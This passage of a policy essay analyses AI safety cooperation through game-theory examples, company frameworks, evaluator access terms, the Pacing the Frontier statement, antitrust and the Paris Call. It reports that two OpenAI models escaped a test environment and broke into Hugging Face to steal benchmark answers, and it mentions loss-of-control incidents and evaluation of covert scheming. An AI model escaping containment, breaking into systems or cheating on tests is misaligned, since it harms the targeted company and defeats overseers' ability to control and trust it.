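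Sabotage is no substitute when there are so many projects. A state with a 90% chance of detecting and stopping each project would have only a 12% chance of stopping all twenty. Defence by safe systems is unreliable when nobody can tell which systems are safe.

The arrangement that fits is therefore a halt enforced worldwide, with controls on chips, limits on research, and an end that depends on evidence of safety. It has to start before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control the running of AI as well as its training, which would take much more intrusive inspections.

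Governments are unlikely to accept all this at once. The draft agreement lets them start with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adopt stricter limits as support grows. Counting chips early would be useful in every case, because governments can relax limits if the tax proves small but can't easily find chips that have already spread. Research to measure the tax is just as urgent, since a reliable estimate could turn this case into one of the two easier ones.

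## How existing commitments have held up

AI companies have so far promised much less than a halt, but their record shows which promises outsiders can check and which ones companies weaken under competition.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that help competing companies cooperate on safety. The first is high trust, which is each company's belief that the others will do their part. The other four determine how much trust a company needs. In the stag hunt described earlier, a company gets 3 if both companies pace, 2 if it races while its rival paces, 0.5 if both race, and 0 if it paces while its rival races. It should therefore pace if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

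| Factor | Meaning | A change that lowers the trust needed from 33% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all cooperate | Pacing together is worth 4, not 3 |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by cheating on the others | Racing against a rival that paces is worth 1, not 2 |
| Low exposure | A company loses little if it cooperates alone | Pacing alone is worth 0.25, not 0 |
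| Shared downside | Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates | Racing together is worth 0.25, not 0.5 |

In this example, protecting a lone cooperator from a small loss helps as much as giving everyone a gain four times as large. Many of the commitments below are weak because companies have tried to limit their risk of such a loss.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can limit its exposure by promising strict safeguards but keeping the right to relax them if a rival has none. OpenAI did this in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most serious risks. The policy allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. But OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that it added little to the overall risk, and remain more protective than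 the rival. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar exception, and Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that whether it adopted its safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

The argument for such clauses is reasonable. If a careless rival has already created the danger, a careful company that keeps its strict safeguards loses customers and removes little of the risk. But the risk grows quickly when several companies reason this way. Suppose a careless company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and four careful ones have a 1% chance each, for a total of 13.5%. If one careful company relaxes its safeguards and its own risk rises to 5%, the total becomes 17%. If all four do, the total becomes 27%, even though each company adds only a few points.

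Companies also decide for themselves whether they have reached the thresholds in their policies. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluator Apollo Research, warned in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints, a company can easily talk itself into cutting safety work short to keep up with competitors.

In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this. It shut down the unreleased model involved, and its chief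 executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge or had chosen a shorter pause of its own.

Promises to public officials may be harder to reinterpret. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that state attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI on decisions such as how soon to resume training after a partial fix. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

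### When one company pays alone

Companies sometimes accept a delay that their rivals have not promised to match. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Outsiders could see that OpenAI didn't release the model, but not how the company used it internally.

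The release of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November suggests that the decision delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than years. OpenAI therefore risked little, and after the summer's incidents another failure could have done it far more harm through lost customers and lawsuits. The successor rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests, so the extra time may have helped, though nobody has published a comparable figure for the shelved model. The case shows that a company will accept a short delay for safety when it sees a private benefit, but not whether it would accept one long enough to lose its lead.

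Anthropic announced two delays on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60–90 days.

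Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's promised 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from far more dangerous systems. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add at most 84 days, while waiting 60–90 days under the industry-wide rule would add 12–18 months. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the industry-wide rule could provide roughly that much time, but Anthropic's own promise could not.

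Much of the difference comes from how much of its lead a developer risks by waiting. If a rival three months behind Anthropic did not wait, a 14-day wait each generation would use up Anthropic's lead after about six generations, and a 60–90 day wait would use it up after one or two.

These delays are also hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides which work is exempt from the wait as safety research. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock market prospectus. The critic accepts that some delay probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay did not affect the products it was selling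 that quarter.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei also promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. The one-page White House Accord, which both companies signed later that month, includes outside evaluators among its "four layers of controls and auditing". President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), so enforcement falls mostly to the companies.

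Anthropic admitted six METR staff in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The table compares some of the terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
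| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, over four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | May not publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Publishes lessons, but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

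NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR has roughly the same access at Anthropic as the company's own risk staff, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. In November METR published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. METR seems to be free to publish what it finds, since this result was inconvenient for a company asking others to slow down.

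OpenAI's terms are further from what Altman promised. METR will study misbehaviour in a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

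Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the programme has a more basic gap. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of the original proposal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the programme as a retreat. OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord and left out Altman's stronger promise.

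As in arms control, secrecy is the main obstacle. Reuters found that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic agreed to more openness as talks went on, so the limits are at least partly a choice.

Even if evaluators had better access, companies would still choose them and sometimes help pay for their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine, yet Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation that Accenture will lead. There are also too few evaluators for the amount of material. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look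 independent at all* (2026), one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

For a rival deciding whether to slow down, how long evaluators have access to a company matters as much as how much they can examine. A six-week assessment can't show whether the company speeds up in the seventh week. Continuing access could, if the evaluators were free to report the change promptly.

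### Pacing the Frontier and its critics

The July statement "Pacing the Frontier" called for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, but its signers did not promise to slow down themselves. A copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatures by the end of the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Five days later, Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324. Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording, which may be one reason the statement requires so little of the companies.

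*Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026) responds to the charge that the statement protects the leading companies from new competitors. O'Callahan, who signed it, says that every signer O'Callahan knows is sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a stronger objection to Amodei's later call, arguing that even if the concern is genuine, Anthropic is winning the race and should not be the one to set its pace. Askell and colleagues, however, warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

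Whom a rule would restrict matters more here than motives. A speed limit on the most advanced models would restrict the leaders most, because nobody else is building such models. Expensive licences, or a ban on training from a leader's outputs, would mainly hurt followers. The July statement leaves open which kind of rule to adopt, so it can't settle the dispute. Anthropic supports both a speed limit and a crackdown on large-scale training from a leader's outputs, so critics and defenders can each find evidence for their view.

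When Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down in September, rival executives agreed in public but may not have meant the same thing. Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies would then keep racing in private, where their rivals have the most trouble checking on them.

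The governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei wants China's cooperation while keeping advanced chips from it. Chinese leaders would then be helping to protect a lead they want to close, so they would gain little from cooperating unless they fear a catastrophe or receive something in return.

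### Competition law and the Paris Call

The antitrust suit that customers filed on 18 September made cooperating riskier. Suppose the risk of damages lowers the value of pacing together in the stag hunt above from 3 to 2.5. A company will then pace only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to pace too, up from 33%. The suit can therefore discourage an agreement even if the companies eventually win.

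An exemption would remove this problem, but companies might also use it to hide ordinary collusion over prices or products. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reduce the legal risk of shared safety research and testing, but a plain agreement to slow down would probably remain illegal. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not have to agree with one another. In November Amodei proposed legislation that includes such limits.

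The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, included governments but committed them to little. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A signatory that does no testing can say testing was not appropriate, so outsiders can check little except whether alerts arrive. Because the terms are vague, signatories risk little by signing, but their signatures also give rivals hardly any evidence of restraint.

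### Warning signs

Outsiders can watch for several signs that cooperation is failing:

- A company relaxes a safeguard because a rival lacks it, or adds a clause that would let it do so.
- A company announces a weaker version of a promise and stops mentioning the original.
- Evaluators lose access, publicly dispute redactions, or report that a company refused to confirm what its employees told them.
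- A company resumes training after a serious incident without showing what it has fixed.
- A waiting period gets shorter, or more kinds of research become exempt from it.
- Companies hold back public releases while their internal models keep improving at full speed.
- Safety staff leave or lose their jobs in disputes over what they may tell outsiders.
- A developer outside the agreement comes within a few months of the leaders.
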